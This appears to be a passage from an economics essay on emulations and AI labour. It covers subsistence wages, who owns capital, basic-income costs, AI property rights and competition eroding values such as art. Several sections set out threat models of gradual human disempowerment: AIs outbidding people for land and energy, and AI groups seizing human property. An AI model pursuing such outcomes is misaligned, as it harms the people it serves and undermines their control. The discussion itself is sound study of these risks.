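In a passage Caplan quotes in another Econlib post, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. He also assumes light regulation. The table shows what could happen to the $60,000 job if each assumption failed, with running costs at $10,000 and employers' total spending unchanged.

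| Assumption | Example of how it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is free apart from the hardware | The state charges $5,000 a year for each copy | 4,000 minds earn $15,000, with nothing left after the charge |
| Many suppliers compete | One family of copies controls every suitable mind and stops at 1,000 | Each earns $60,000 and has $50,000 left |
| There is no wage floor | The law sets a minimum of $30,000 | 2,000 minds work and have $20,000 left, and the other 4,000 never run |
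| There is no quota | The law allows only 3,000 copies | The wage is $20,000, but whoever holds the permits could take the extra $10,000 |

A charge on copying helps the workers only if the state gives them the money. The other changes can create a surplus, but only if nobody gets around them. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a country which banned uploading would only delay it, because some other country would go ahead. In the book he adds that limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which he thinks is hard to manage.

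The family in the second row would have good reason to limit how many copies it makes. Copies of one person may trust one another more than siblings do, and Hanson expected some families to agree centrally on how many to make. How much they could charge would depend on their nearest rival. Suppose another family works half as fast and also costs $10,000 a year per mind. Employers would need two of these slower workers, for $20,000, to replace one of the faster ones, so the faster family could not charge much more than $20,000. A rival that was 90% as fast would lower the limit to about $11,100. A family could therefore protect a comfortable income if it had a rare talent, but probably not if hundreds of other families could do the job nearly as well. It would also have to guard every copy, because thieves who stole one could copy it millions of times.

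### When demand grows too

Demand for labor might grow because the minds would also be customers and a richer economy might want more of everything. But to keep wages up permanently, demand would have to keep growing faster than people could build hardware and copy minds onto it. If employers in the example doubled their spending to $120 million, the wage would rise to $20,000. It would then fall with each new copy, returning to $10,000 once another 6,000 had started work.

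A hardware shortage would not help the workers much either. With only 3,000 suitable computers, the job would pay $20,000, but minds that wanted to run would bid up the rent until the computers' owners received the whole wage. Shortages of other equipment push the wage down directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains that if the labour supply grows much faster than things like railways, each extra worker adds less to output and can earn less.

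The demand argument works better for humans whose customers specifically want a human. In one version of Hanson's 2001 model, people pay for the status of being served by a real person. If such jobs keep labour's exponent at 0.05 rather than zero, human wages rise along with world output, even though machines do nearly everything else. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This would not help an emulation unless customers also came to prefer an original to its copies.

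### Wei Dai's list

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, collects six ways to avoid a subsistence future. Dai wrote mainly with humans in mind, and some of his suggestions work less well for emulations. Disasters might keep a human population down, because it recovers slowly from a plague, as England's did. But a population of emulations that could double in a month would recover from a halving within that month. Dai also suggested that ideas might spread by diverting people's time and money away from having children. Copying would make this less likely, because a copied emulation starts with all the original's values, including any wish to make more copies.

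Two of his scenarios rely on deliberate population limits, set either by a world government or by separate nations with defences strong enough to keep others out. Hanson replied that strong defences might keep the median income high in those nations, but not in the world as a whole. That is true, but someone who mainly wants some prosperous societies to survive does not need the whole world to prosper. One commenter compared breeding limits to the signals that stop cells in a healthy body from dividing. The immune system also kills most of the cells that ignore those signals, and a society would presumably need some equivalent.

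Dai suggested that a nation with too many people and too few machines would lose power to its rivals, so competition would limit population. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory, but on one reading they were both right. A nation trying to maximise its output after paying for its workers' upkeep will stop adding minds when the last one produces just what it costs to run. In a competitive labour market, wages also reach subsistence at that point. Any surplus then comes from the nation's machines and land, as the landowners' rent did in the earlier example.

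Hanson said his claims were mostly about median income, because theory predicts medians more clearly than averages. Dai answered that one person with half the world's income could preserve a good deal of nature while everyone else lived at subsistence. So even if the typical worker earns only subsistence wages, the economy as a whole may still have income to spare.

### When growth has to stop

In Dai's last scenario, growth never ends. Hanson thinks physics rules this out, and his argument applies to humans as well as emulations. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows tenfold about every 50 years. In 4,000 years it would grow by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If it doubled every month, it would reach that size in about 22 years, so growth that fast could only be brief. Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar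 time, though it would feel like thousands of years to minds running at high speed.

Growth could last longer if people kept finding ways to get more value from each atom. Dai pointed out that Hanson had once written of knowing no law against this. Hanson replied that he couldn't prove what future physics would allow but could estimate the limits from current physics. He also argues that minds like ours can get only so much value from ever more detailed art and entertainment. Once all matter is in use and useful inventions have become rare, output would barely grow. Even slow population growth would then catch up with it, since a population growing 0.1% a year doubles every 700 years.

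Physical limits strongly support Hanson's claim that growth must end, so an economy cannot keep outgrowing its population forever. Poverty is less certain to follow, because a population that stopped growing while it was still rich could stay rich indefinitely. He thinks this would require either one government that controlled reproduction everywhere or many local governments that all enforced similar rules.

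### Today's AI agents have no wage to lose

The emulations in Hanson's argument earn wages, pay for their hardware and can run out of money. Today's AI agents have no income of their own, because customers pay the companies that run them. The 2001 model covers both cases, since investors can recover their money from the wages of machines that repay their debts or from machines that they own outright. In both cases, competition pushes the price of the work towards its cost. When the price reaches cost, an emulation loses the money that paid for its free time, while the owner of an AI agent loses profit.

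The closest present-day counterpart to the falling cost of running an emulation is the year-to-year change in what buyers pay for AI work of a fixed standard, but the comparison is loose. An AI company can train a smaller model to do the same job with less computing, while Hanson assumes that engineers can make only limited changes to an emulation, so its running cost falls mainly with the price of hardware. Prices can also differ from running costs, because a company may sell at a loss to attract customers or charge extra to recover what it spent on training. And if the price of a task fell from $10 to $1, we still couldn't infer how much a digital worker would have left to live on, because no such worker is collecting the money.

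## If labour earns only subsistence, who holds the wealth?

When a worker's wage only just covers its running costs, the rest of what the economy produces still goes to somebody. Computers, power stations, factories and land all have owners, who charge for their use. Suppose an economy of digital minds produces 1,000 credits a year:

| Who receives the income | Income | Cost of power and of replacing worn-out equipment | Left for owners |
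|---|---|---|---|
| Digital workers, who pay it all to the owners of hardware and power stations | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Owners of factories and other machines | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Owners of land and minerals | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The workers have nothing to spare, but the economy has a surplus of 400 credits a year, which the owners could spend on concerts or more factories. Humans could live very well on part of that surplus if they owned enough of the assets. Many would need this income because their wages might not last.

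### What human workers would earn

Past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI could instead compete with people in nearly all mental work, leaving them with much less work to move into. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on this argument and adds that households would lose most of their spending power unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

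Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below what a human needs to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. He has in mind a technology that can replace people at every task, including physical ones. His reasoning starts from a formula like the one in the Malthusian model, with capital added:

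Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

L is the number of workers (human or AI), K is the stock of capital, and W is the supply of land, which stands for anything that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is again what the last worker adds to output.

Suppose a, b and c are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, which is roughly how income divides today between labour, capital and natural resources. If AI multiplies the number of workers by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If factories, roads and other capital also multiply by 1,000, wages fall by only 29%, and technology that is 41% better would make up the difference. So wages depend heavily on how quickly the AI workers can build more capital to work with.

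Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years, since a larger population of AIs would also invent more. But he agrees with Hanson that physical limits must eventually stop this. Once technology stops improving, adding workers and machines to the same land pushes wages down. In an economy of humans alone, starvation would eventually make workers scarce enough for wages to recover. But AIs that needed less energy than humans could keep working at a lower wage, and might bid up the price of land until people could no longer afford food.

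This argument supports an eventual fall in wages better than it supports any particular date for it. Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits, so a wage crash by 2125 requires either growth fast enough to reach those limits or AI workers that multiply much faster than the equipment they use. He also allows that regulation could protect human jobs and that some customers may prefer human workers.

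Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, so someone whose day's work would take $30 of computing would earn about $30 a day. Labour's share of output still falls towards zero, because computing keeps expanding while the number of people doesn't. Output grows in proportion to computing, and nothing like Barnett's land gets scarcer as computers multiply, so human pay can shrink to a trivial part of the economy without falling in absolute terms.

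Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an earlier stage, in which AI replaces only some workers. They assume that people have to build AI and that the number of people in each of three groups is fixed. As AI improves, workers it can replace, such as translators and routine coders, earn less in absolute terms. Pay for doctors, teachers and others it helps but can't replace rises in line with GDP, and pay for the engineers who build it rises faster.

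Since total output grows, a government could tax the engineers and leave every group better off. The tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living would rise at first, then fall as the engineers became so rich that a small fraction of their pay was enough. Sharing the gains equally would require a rate that kept rising. All this depends on some work remaining that AI cannot do. If digital minds could also teach, practise medicine and build AI, they would displace the winners in this model too, and a tax on wages would raise very little.

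### Why comparative advantage may not help

A common reply is that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if they are worse at every task. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a human can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a report, so the human should cook and the AI should write.

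That is correct, but comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the cook earns. If hardware is scarce and an hour of the AI's time costs $1,000, a meal cooked by the AI costs $50, and the human can earn up to $100 an hour by cooking two. If copying lowers the AI's hourly cost to $1, the human's comparative advantage is unchanged, but the same meal costs five cents and the human earns at most ten cents an hour.

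Barnett makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that comparative advantage shows people gain from trade, but the gain could be as small as ten cents an hour. Comparative advantage protects human wages when something limits the supply of AI workers or when customers specifically want a human, but not when anyone can add another AI worker for less than it costs to feed a person.

### Living on assets

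In a 2009 Econlib post, Caplan accepted Hanson's argument that population growth would eventually overtake economic growth and push average income down, but he thought individual families could escape. Parents worried about falling incomes could have fewer children and put the savings into a trust. If the trust bought land, capital or other assets that become more valuable as population rises, other people's large families would make these parents' descendants richer. The descendants would be a shrinking minority, but they would not die out as long as they replaced themselves.

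He also thought that people at subsistence might live better than the word suggests. Children would become very expensive relative to everything else, so anyone who didn't have one could afford an enormous amount of art, science and entertainment.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, apply a similar argument to full automation. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but living standards to rise sharply because people also have income from investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

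Human owners can grow much richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose humans own everything at the start, total wealth grows with output at 20% a year, and the human share shrinks by 5% a year. Human wealth then grows by 14% a year, since 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14.

| Years | Total wealth | Human share | Human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 60% | 3.7 |
| 25 | 95 | 28% | 26 |
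| 50 | 9,100 | 7.7% | 700 |

If humans start out owning everything, total wealth grows by 20% a year and the human share shrinks by 5% a year, then after 50 years humans would own less than a twelfth of the world's wealth but be 700 times richer. At that growth rate, they would become poorer in absolute terms only if their share shrank by more than a sixth every year. If growth slowed to 2% and the share kept shrinking by 5%, human wealth would fall by about 3% a year.

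These figures also measure wealth in goods the economy can make more of. Land may be different. If its price rises by 20% a year along with output, people whose wealth grows by 14% can buy 5% less of it each year. Suppose feeding everyone takes one ten-thousandth of the world's land and energy. At a 5% annual decline, the human share would fall to that level after about 180 years, when people would have to spend everything they owned on food. Someone who already owned a farm and never had to sell it would be safe. Caplan's advice about which assets to hold therefore matters at least as much as his advice to save.

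### Who has assets to live on

Most people own very little of the capital that would gain from automation. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42% owned no shares, and the poorer half of households held about 1% of household-owned stock. Much of what poorer families own is housing, and ordinary houses are not used in automated production.

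Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this inequality much worse. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich save more and earn better returns, so their share of wealth tends to grow. In the past, accumulation largely limited itself because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so more capital per worker lowered the return on each machine and made workers more valuable. When robots can do the workers' part, capital can keep growing without making human labour more valuable.

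The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. If nearly all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. An economy would have that score if 5% of people split all the income equally and the other 95% got nothing. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

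In practice, some investors would probably earn higher returns than others. Fast-growing companies often stay private, which keeps small investors out. The private share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining imported machines with underused labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

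Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks easier automation is not enough to conclude that labour will earn almost nothing. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital will keep growing only if investors earn enough to offset depreciation and compensate them for waiting, however much capital already exists. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine must earn at least 33% a year. If returns fall below that, investment slows and labour's share of income might stop falling at, say, 30%.

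Albrecht is right that labour's share could fall a long way without reaching zero. His point about depreciation is weaker. Hardware loses much of its value because next year's hardware is better or cheaper, which means the same savings will buy more computing next year.

He also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. Savers who get too little after tax would spend their money instead of investing it, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it is weaker once wages have collapsed, since someone who earns ten cents an hour has little to lose from a pay cut and a lot to gain from a share of the tax.

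In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that inequality among humans would be a problem in itself. He would gladly live on a thousand times his present wealth, without ageing, while others owned galaxies. He acknowledges the better reason to worry, which is that very rich people can turn their money into political power and could use it to abolish the tax that supports everyone else.

### What a worldwide basic income would cost

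People without assets would need others to support them. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough, given how rich a fully automated economy would be. Today the tax would have to be very large. The Americans in the guaranteed-income trial described earlier received $1,000 a month. Giving that to all 8.2 billion people would cost about $98 trillion a year, nearly 90% of a world output of around $110 trillion. A payment of $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 8%. A tax of 1% of world output would give each person roughly $134 a year.

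Fast growth would quickly make the $1,000 payment easier to afford. If output grew by 20% a year and population stayed the same, the payment would cost about 8% of output after 13 years and less than 1% after 25. At 3% growth, getting below 1% would take more than 150 years. The payment would be hard to afford if wages collapsed before output had grown much, for example because AI workers multiplied faster than factories and farms.

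A fixed payment in dollars could also lose its value. If AIs bid up the price of land and energy, $1,000 a month might not buy enough food, even if it could buy endless films. Paying everyone a fixed share of world income would protect them better, although the share would still have to be large enough to buy scarce goods.

Collecting enough tax to support everyone may be harder than producing enough wealth to do so. The companies with the largest profits might all be in a few countries, whose voters would have to support billions of foreigners. Investors could also move their capital to avoid the tax. Trammell and Patel imagine someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100%, it would take a year. A country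 that refused to join a global tax might therefore soon outgrow the ones that joined, and become too powerful for them to punish.

### Whether states would protect human owners

This assumes that governments keep enforcing people's claims. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers. People can vote, strike and refuse to buy things, but even a ruler who ignores all that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

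They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but AI systems direct more and more of the economy. In the absolute case, people cannot obtain basic necessities, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that humans need. The table of human wealth describes the relative case as long as the law protects human property. The danger is that people in the relative case would have little power to prevent the absolute one.

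Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of human labour. They point out that people can have power through their ability to destroy things as well as through work that others need, and technology may spread that ability more widely. They suggest a society might find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared, just as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped giving them enough exercise.

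Kulveit or one of his co-authors replies, in a comment on their essay, that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so a state that ran mainly on machines would have less to fear from them and good reason to keep fewer humans around. This seems a fair answer to the argument about destruction, though it does not rule out courts, constitutions or other ways of sharing power.

The same comment summarises an argument by Beren Millidge that humans may lose their capital even if nobody takes it. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and AIs would usually know before humans which ones were worth buying. A family that owned stables in 1900 could lose most of its money as cars replaced horses, even if none of it was stolen or taxed.

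In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason to expect humans to keep their property. He notes that the other American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, since they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. They don't, he argues, because people in every other state would wonder whether their property was next and would stop investing. He thinks a large group of AIs that owned property would face the same problem, because taking everything from humans, even those who no longer did useful work, would make each AI less sure of keeping what it had.

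Assadi accepts that this can fail. A single AI stronger than everyone else would have nobody to reassure, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. They might also agree to let only AIs own things. His most troubling example is Tasmania, where European settlers killed much of the native population in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He expects a gradual mixing of human and AI institutions to be much safer than a sudden meeting between two separate societies.

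Even gradual change may not be enough. Mowshowitz observes that powerful groups have often taken property from weaker ones while respecting each other's, and many slave-owning societies had reliable courts for everyone who was not a slave. Assadi's argument works best when it would be hard to separate those who can own things from those who can't. Humans and AIs would be fairly easy to separate, unless they owned companies together or people became emulations.

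The pressure might also come through ordinary politics. One reader told Caplan that large families who outnumbered the wealthy minority he described would call its fortune unfair and vote to redistribute it. Digital minds with votes could do the same to human shareholders, and they would not obviously be wrong.

### When digital minds own property

The 400 credits in the first table need not belong to humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. Without such rights, they think, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would badly harm both. Rights would let them make many small trades instead, which would give each side something to lose from a fight.

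Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. His version relies instead on AIs wanting to protect what they own. He also thinks property rights would give companies a reason to train AIs that willingly pay back the cost of creating them.

Mowshowitz objects that if AIs can own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best investors will be AIs investing for themselves. Human owners might well lose their wealth this way, but that doesn't mean most digital minds would be rich. A typical digital worker that earns only its running costs has nothing to invest. The rich ones would be those that had saved before copying brought wages down, had received gifts, or were unusually good at investing. Digital minds could hold nearly all the wealth while billions of them owned nothing.

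Owning even a modest amount of wealth would make a large difference to a mind such as the digital musician, who gave up playing when its pay fell to three-quarters of a credit an hour. If it went back to working 18 hours a day and playing for the other six, it would earn 13.5 credits a day, leaving it 4.5 short of the 18 it needs to keep running. At a 5% return, shares worth about 32,850 credits, or five times its annual running cost, would cover the gap. If it then copied itself and gave the copy half the shares, each would receive 2.25 credits a day. That equals three hours' pay, so each could play for three hours and work the other 21.

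## How can competition remove values that do not pay?

Shares can pay for the digital musician's free time, but every credit it spends on playing is one it can't reinvest. Suppose it spends its entire 5% annual return on playing, while a neighbour who starts with the same shares reinvests everything. After about 94 years, the neighbour owns 100 times as much. The musician is no poorer than before and plays as much as ever, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about a hundredth.

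Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls minds like the musician eudaemonic agents, meaning they spend part of their resources on activities valuable in themselves. The neighbour is a fitness-maximiser, which spends everything on its own growth, survival and copying. Bostrom worries that fitness-maximisers could crowd out eudaemonic agents even if hardly anyone wanted that.

### How fast the spenders fall behind

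Take two lineages, each consisting of a mind and all its copies. One grows at a rate r per year. The other could grow equally fast but spends a fraction s of its growth on things it enjoys. If they start level, then after t years:

slower lineage ÷ faster lineage = e^(−s·r·t)

With s at 10% and growth of 3% a year, the slower lineage falls to a hundredth of the faster one in about 1,535 years. With growth of 100% a year, it takes about 46 years. (Both rates compound continuously.) What matters is how much growth happens, however long it takes:

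| Faster lineage has grown | Slower lineage has grown | Slower as a share of faster | Years at 3% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8-fold | 79% | 77 | 2.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 500-fold | 50% | 230 | 6.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 251,000-fold | 25% | 461 | 14 |
| 1 trillion-fold | 63 billion-fold | 6.3% | 921 | 28 |
| 10^20-fold | 10^18-fold | 1% | 1,535 | 46 |

Even in the last row, the slower lineage ends up vastly larger than it started. Spending 10% on music is a fairly small disadvantage unless growth is extremely large. The formula also counts only spending that slows growth. If six hours of music made a mind more productive during the other 18, the music might not slow growth.

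Bostrom thinks a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents would be a disaster even if their numbers did not fall, because fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. But he also allows that some fitness-maximisers could be beneficial. Robots that owned property and felt nothing might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of the economy but enlarge the economy so much that those agents were still better off.

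The slower lineage doesn't have to shrink in absolute terms until resources run out. Expanding into space would not postpone this for long. Bostrom points out that a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while its population could grow exponentially. If resources are evenly spread, the civilisation's supply would grow by about 3% a year after 100 years of expansion and by 0.3% a year after 1,000.

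After growth reaches its limit, one lineage can expand only if another contracts. Suppose the lineages reach that limit at the third row of the table, and the faster one keeps gaining on the slower one by 0.3% a year. After another 1,000 years, the slower lineage has fallen from 251,000 times its original size to about 15,000 times, and it is still shrinking.

Secure property rights could stop this, because a lineage that never sold its hardware could stay at 251,000 forever. Bostrom doubts those rights would remain secure. Powerful fitness-maximisers might seize property in a coup, steal it a little at a time, or lobby for laws that favoured them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects them to lose on balance because they would be less productive.

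He does not think eudaemonic agents would necessarily lose a war, though. The two types would probably not fight on opposite sides, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning coalition. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those agents would be safe for good.

Eudaemonic agents may die out even if many minds want them to survive. If a million minds all hope that somebody will still be playing music in the far future, each can see that its own contribution would make almost no difference. So each spends its money on something else, and nobody ends up playing music.

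### Copying and editing

Selection is the process by which faster-growing types come to make up more of a population. It requires that individuals differ, that their offspring resemble them, and that the differences affect how fast they multiply. Human tastes meet these conditions only loosely. Musicians often have children who don't care for music. As Bostrom observes, anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, but very few people do.

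Fast, exact copying would let selection act much more quickly on digital minds, but it could also protect their values. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes and checks on each new copy to make random mutations negligible. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that their owners could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. A population consisting only of music lovers might therefore stay that way for a very long time.

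The population would probably not start out like that, but Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could, and a few would be enough. Minds would also gain new ideas and abilities, with effects that nobody could fully predict. He suggests that before altering itself, a mind could make a "safety pact" that lets a trusted copy undo changes the original would not have approved of. This would help a mind keep its values if it wanted to, but it would not stop rivals from happily giving up theirs.

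Editing digital minds makes selection stronger because useful changes don't have to arise by chance. An employer could try a thousand changes to a translator's mind and copy whichever version did the most work.

Selection doesn't always reduce a trait to zero, however. Suppose competition reduces the number of music lovers relative to fitness-maximisers by 0.3% a year, but one in every 10,000 fitness-maximisers takes up music each year. The music lovers would settle at about 3% of the population, because new ones would appear as fast as competition removed them. Music would disappear altogether only if something also stopped minds from discovering it.

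### Two futures Bostrom fears

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate emulations into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. An emulation no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent a module whenever it does its accounts. It can also hire a better language module to express its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they gradually lose out to rivals that outsource.

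Competition might eventually leave no conscious minds at all. Bostrom suspects that minds like ours may be efficient only because neurons cannot be copied and are hard to connect across brains. Without those limits, the most productive systems might be single modules or enormous colonies of them, and these might not be conscious. We usually assume that a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and that a surgeon who removes a damaged part of someone's brain does not wrong that part. A world run by such systems could be richer and more complex than ours without containing anyone whose welfare mattered. Bostrom would not mind if conscious machines replaced biological humans, but he fears that these machines would not be conscious.

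The step from outsourcing to unconsciousness is the weakest part of this scenario. A human brain consists of parts that don't seem to be conscious on their own, so a colony of modules might also be conscious as a whole. Bostrom shows only that we have no good reason to assume consciousness would be a competitive advantage, not that it would be a disadvantage. He also accepts that modules might work well only when tailored to one another, so the most efficient package could be a mind of roughly human size.

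In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but have stopped doing most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing and friendship partly because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That enjoyment might not help a worker whose job is to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. If constant, repetitive work produced the most copies, minds would end up doing that work.

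This outcome needs fewer assumptions, since it follows from the wage argument if leisure doesn't make workers more productive. The workers wouldn't necessarily be miserable. Assadi thinks competition might give digital minds more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. If it gave them joy, they could be as satisfied as the mind that wanted fourteen stars, even though their world had lost art and friendship.

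Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition would lead to them by default. He argues against what he calls the "Panglossian" view, that because evolution has produced consciousness and civilisation, we can trust it to keep improving things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does credit competition between firms with lower prices and a growing variety of products, and competition in science with favouring true ideas. But Bostrom points out that our own past is a biased sample. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, people on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress.

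He is more confident that if competition would lead to one of these futures by default, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) could prevent it.

### Whether art could survive as a way of showing off

Many animals devote a lot of energy to things that seem useless. A peacock's tail is a burden, and biologists explain it as a signal that only a healthy peacock can sustain. Human dancing, poetry and expensive clothes may partly serve the same purpose, by showing qualities that others cannot easily see. Digital minds might therefore keep making art because it helps them win mates, allies or customers.

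Bostrom cannot rule out that displays such as playing the violin would survive as proof of a mind's qualities, but he sees several problems with the idea. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but digital minds could reproduce by copying. They might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already look at bank statements and ownership certificates instead of checking whether a borrower wears a Rolex. An auditor that could inspect a digital mind directly might verify its skills and honesty with much less effort than it takes to learn the violin.

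Even if extravagant displays survived, they might not be worth having. Some evolved displays are beautiful, such as the nightingale's song, but others, such as a toad's croak, are not. Gang violence can also be a display, and Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

The auditing argument seems the strongest of these. It works well for a translator's speed, which an auditor can test, but less well for qualities such as good taste, since a client may be able to judge a composer's taste only by listening to the music. The need to listen would preserve art only where someone was already willing to pay for it, so it would not protect a musician who plays without an audience.

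### When nothing is left to trim

The blogger Scott Alexander is more confident than Bostrom that competition would destroy these things. In his Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that Malthusian competition, combined with the ability to edit one's own mind and other people's, necessarily removes everything that isn't as productive as possible. He expects love, family, art and hobbies to disappear. The title refers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes a society of technological marvels without any conscious beings as "a Disneyland with no children".

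Alexander's main addition is that workers could be edited. In the simple arithmetic, music disappears because music lovers leave fewer copies, and its disappearance can take centuries. Editing could remove the love of music from existing workers.

He also imagines this process ending with agents that still have choices in theory, but would die if they made any choice except the most profitable one. A few might give up some income on principle during the first million years, and then they would die out. At 3% growth a year, a lineage that spends only 0.015% of its growth on music would fall to a hundredth of its rival's size over a million years. The survivors might be tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex. To an outsider, a region full of them would look more like a place with strange laws of physics than an economy.

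Alexander finds a little hope in that image. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and moving and self-copying patterns can form even though the cells have no goals. He speculates that similar patterns might form in the activity of these agents and eventually evolve into conscious creatures who lived much as we do, without knowing what their world was made of. He warns readers that everything after the halfway point of his piece should have been a science fiction story, and he thinks a singleton is more likely than this future.

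"Necessarily" is too strong even for the less speculative half. Competition removes what slows growth, but love or friendship might speed growth by helping colleagues trust one another. Editing also works only if someone knows which changes help, and a mind living on investments could refuse an edit that would help it earn more. Alexander is right, though, that if editing were cheap, values could disappear sooner than slow displacement would suggest.

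Later the same month, in *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander applied the idea well beyond digital minds. He uses the name Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, for situations in which competitors gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Once they have all done this, none of them is ahead and all are worse off. The two musicians who spent all their free time upgrading their concert halls were in this position.

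### Farming as a change that nobody chose

The spread of farming may be the best historical example. Assadi uses it to illustrate how competition can take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it supported more people. When the two kinds of society fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone lived by it.

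Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake because nobody decided on it for humanity as a whole. Stone Age people couldn't make a worldwide decision, and Assadi thinks most would probably have rejected farming if they could.

Very small differences in growth would have been enough. If farming populations had grown just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than their neighbours, their numbers relative to those neighbours would have risen a hundredfold in about 4,600 years.

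Assadi calls this account a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and it allows that many people may have taken up farming willingly. A family could choose to plant a few crops to get through a bad year without choosing the world that followed. His broader point still holds, because a series of sensible local choices can lead to an outcome that few would have picked.

The spread of farming is good evidence that competition can make a worse life nearly universal, but much weaker evidence that it can remove what people care about for its own sake. People lost a way of life and probably ate worse, but they kept music, stories, friendship and play. These may have put farming societies at very little disadvantage, or may have helped hold them together. Farmers also couldn't edit their children to stop them wanting these things.

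Competition doesn't seem to determine everything today, either. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi argues that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Religions and constitutions have features that have lasted for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete.

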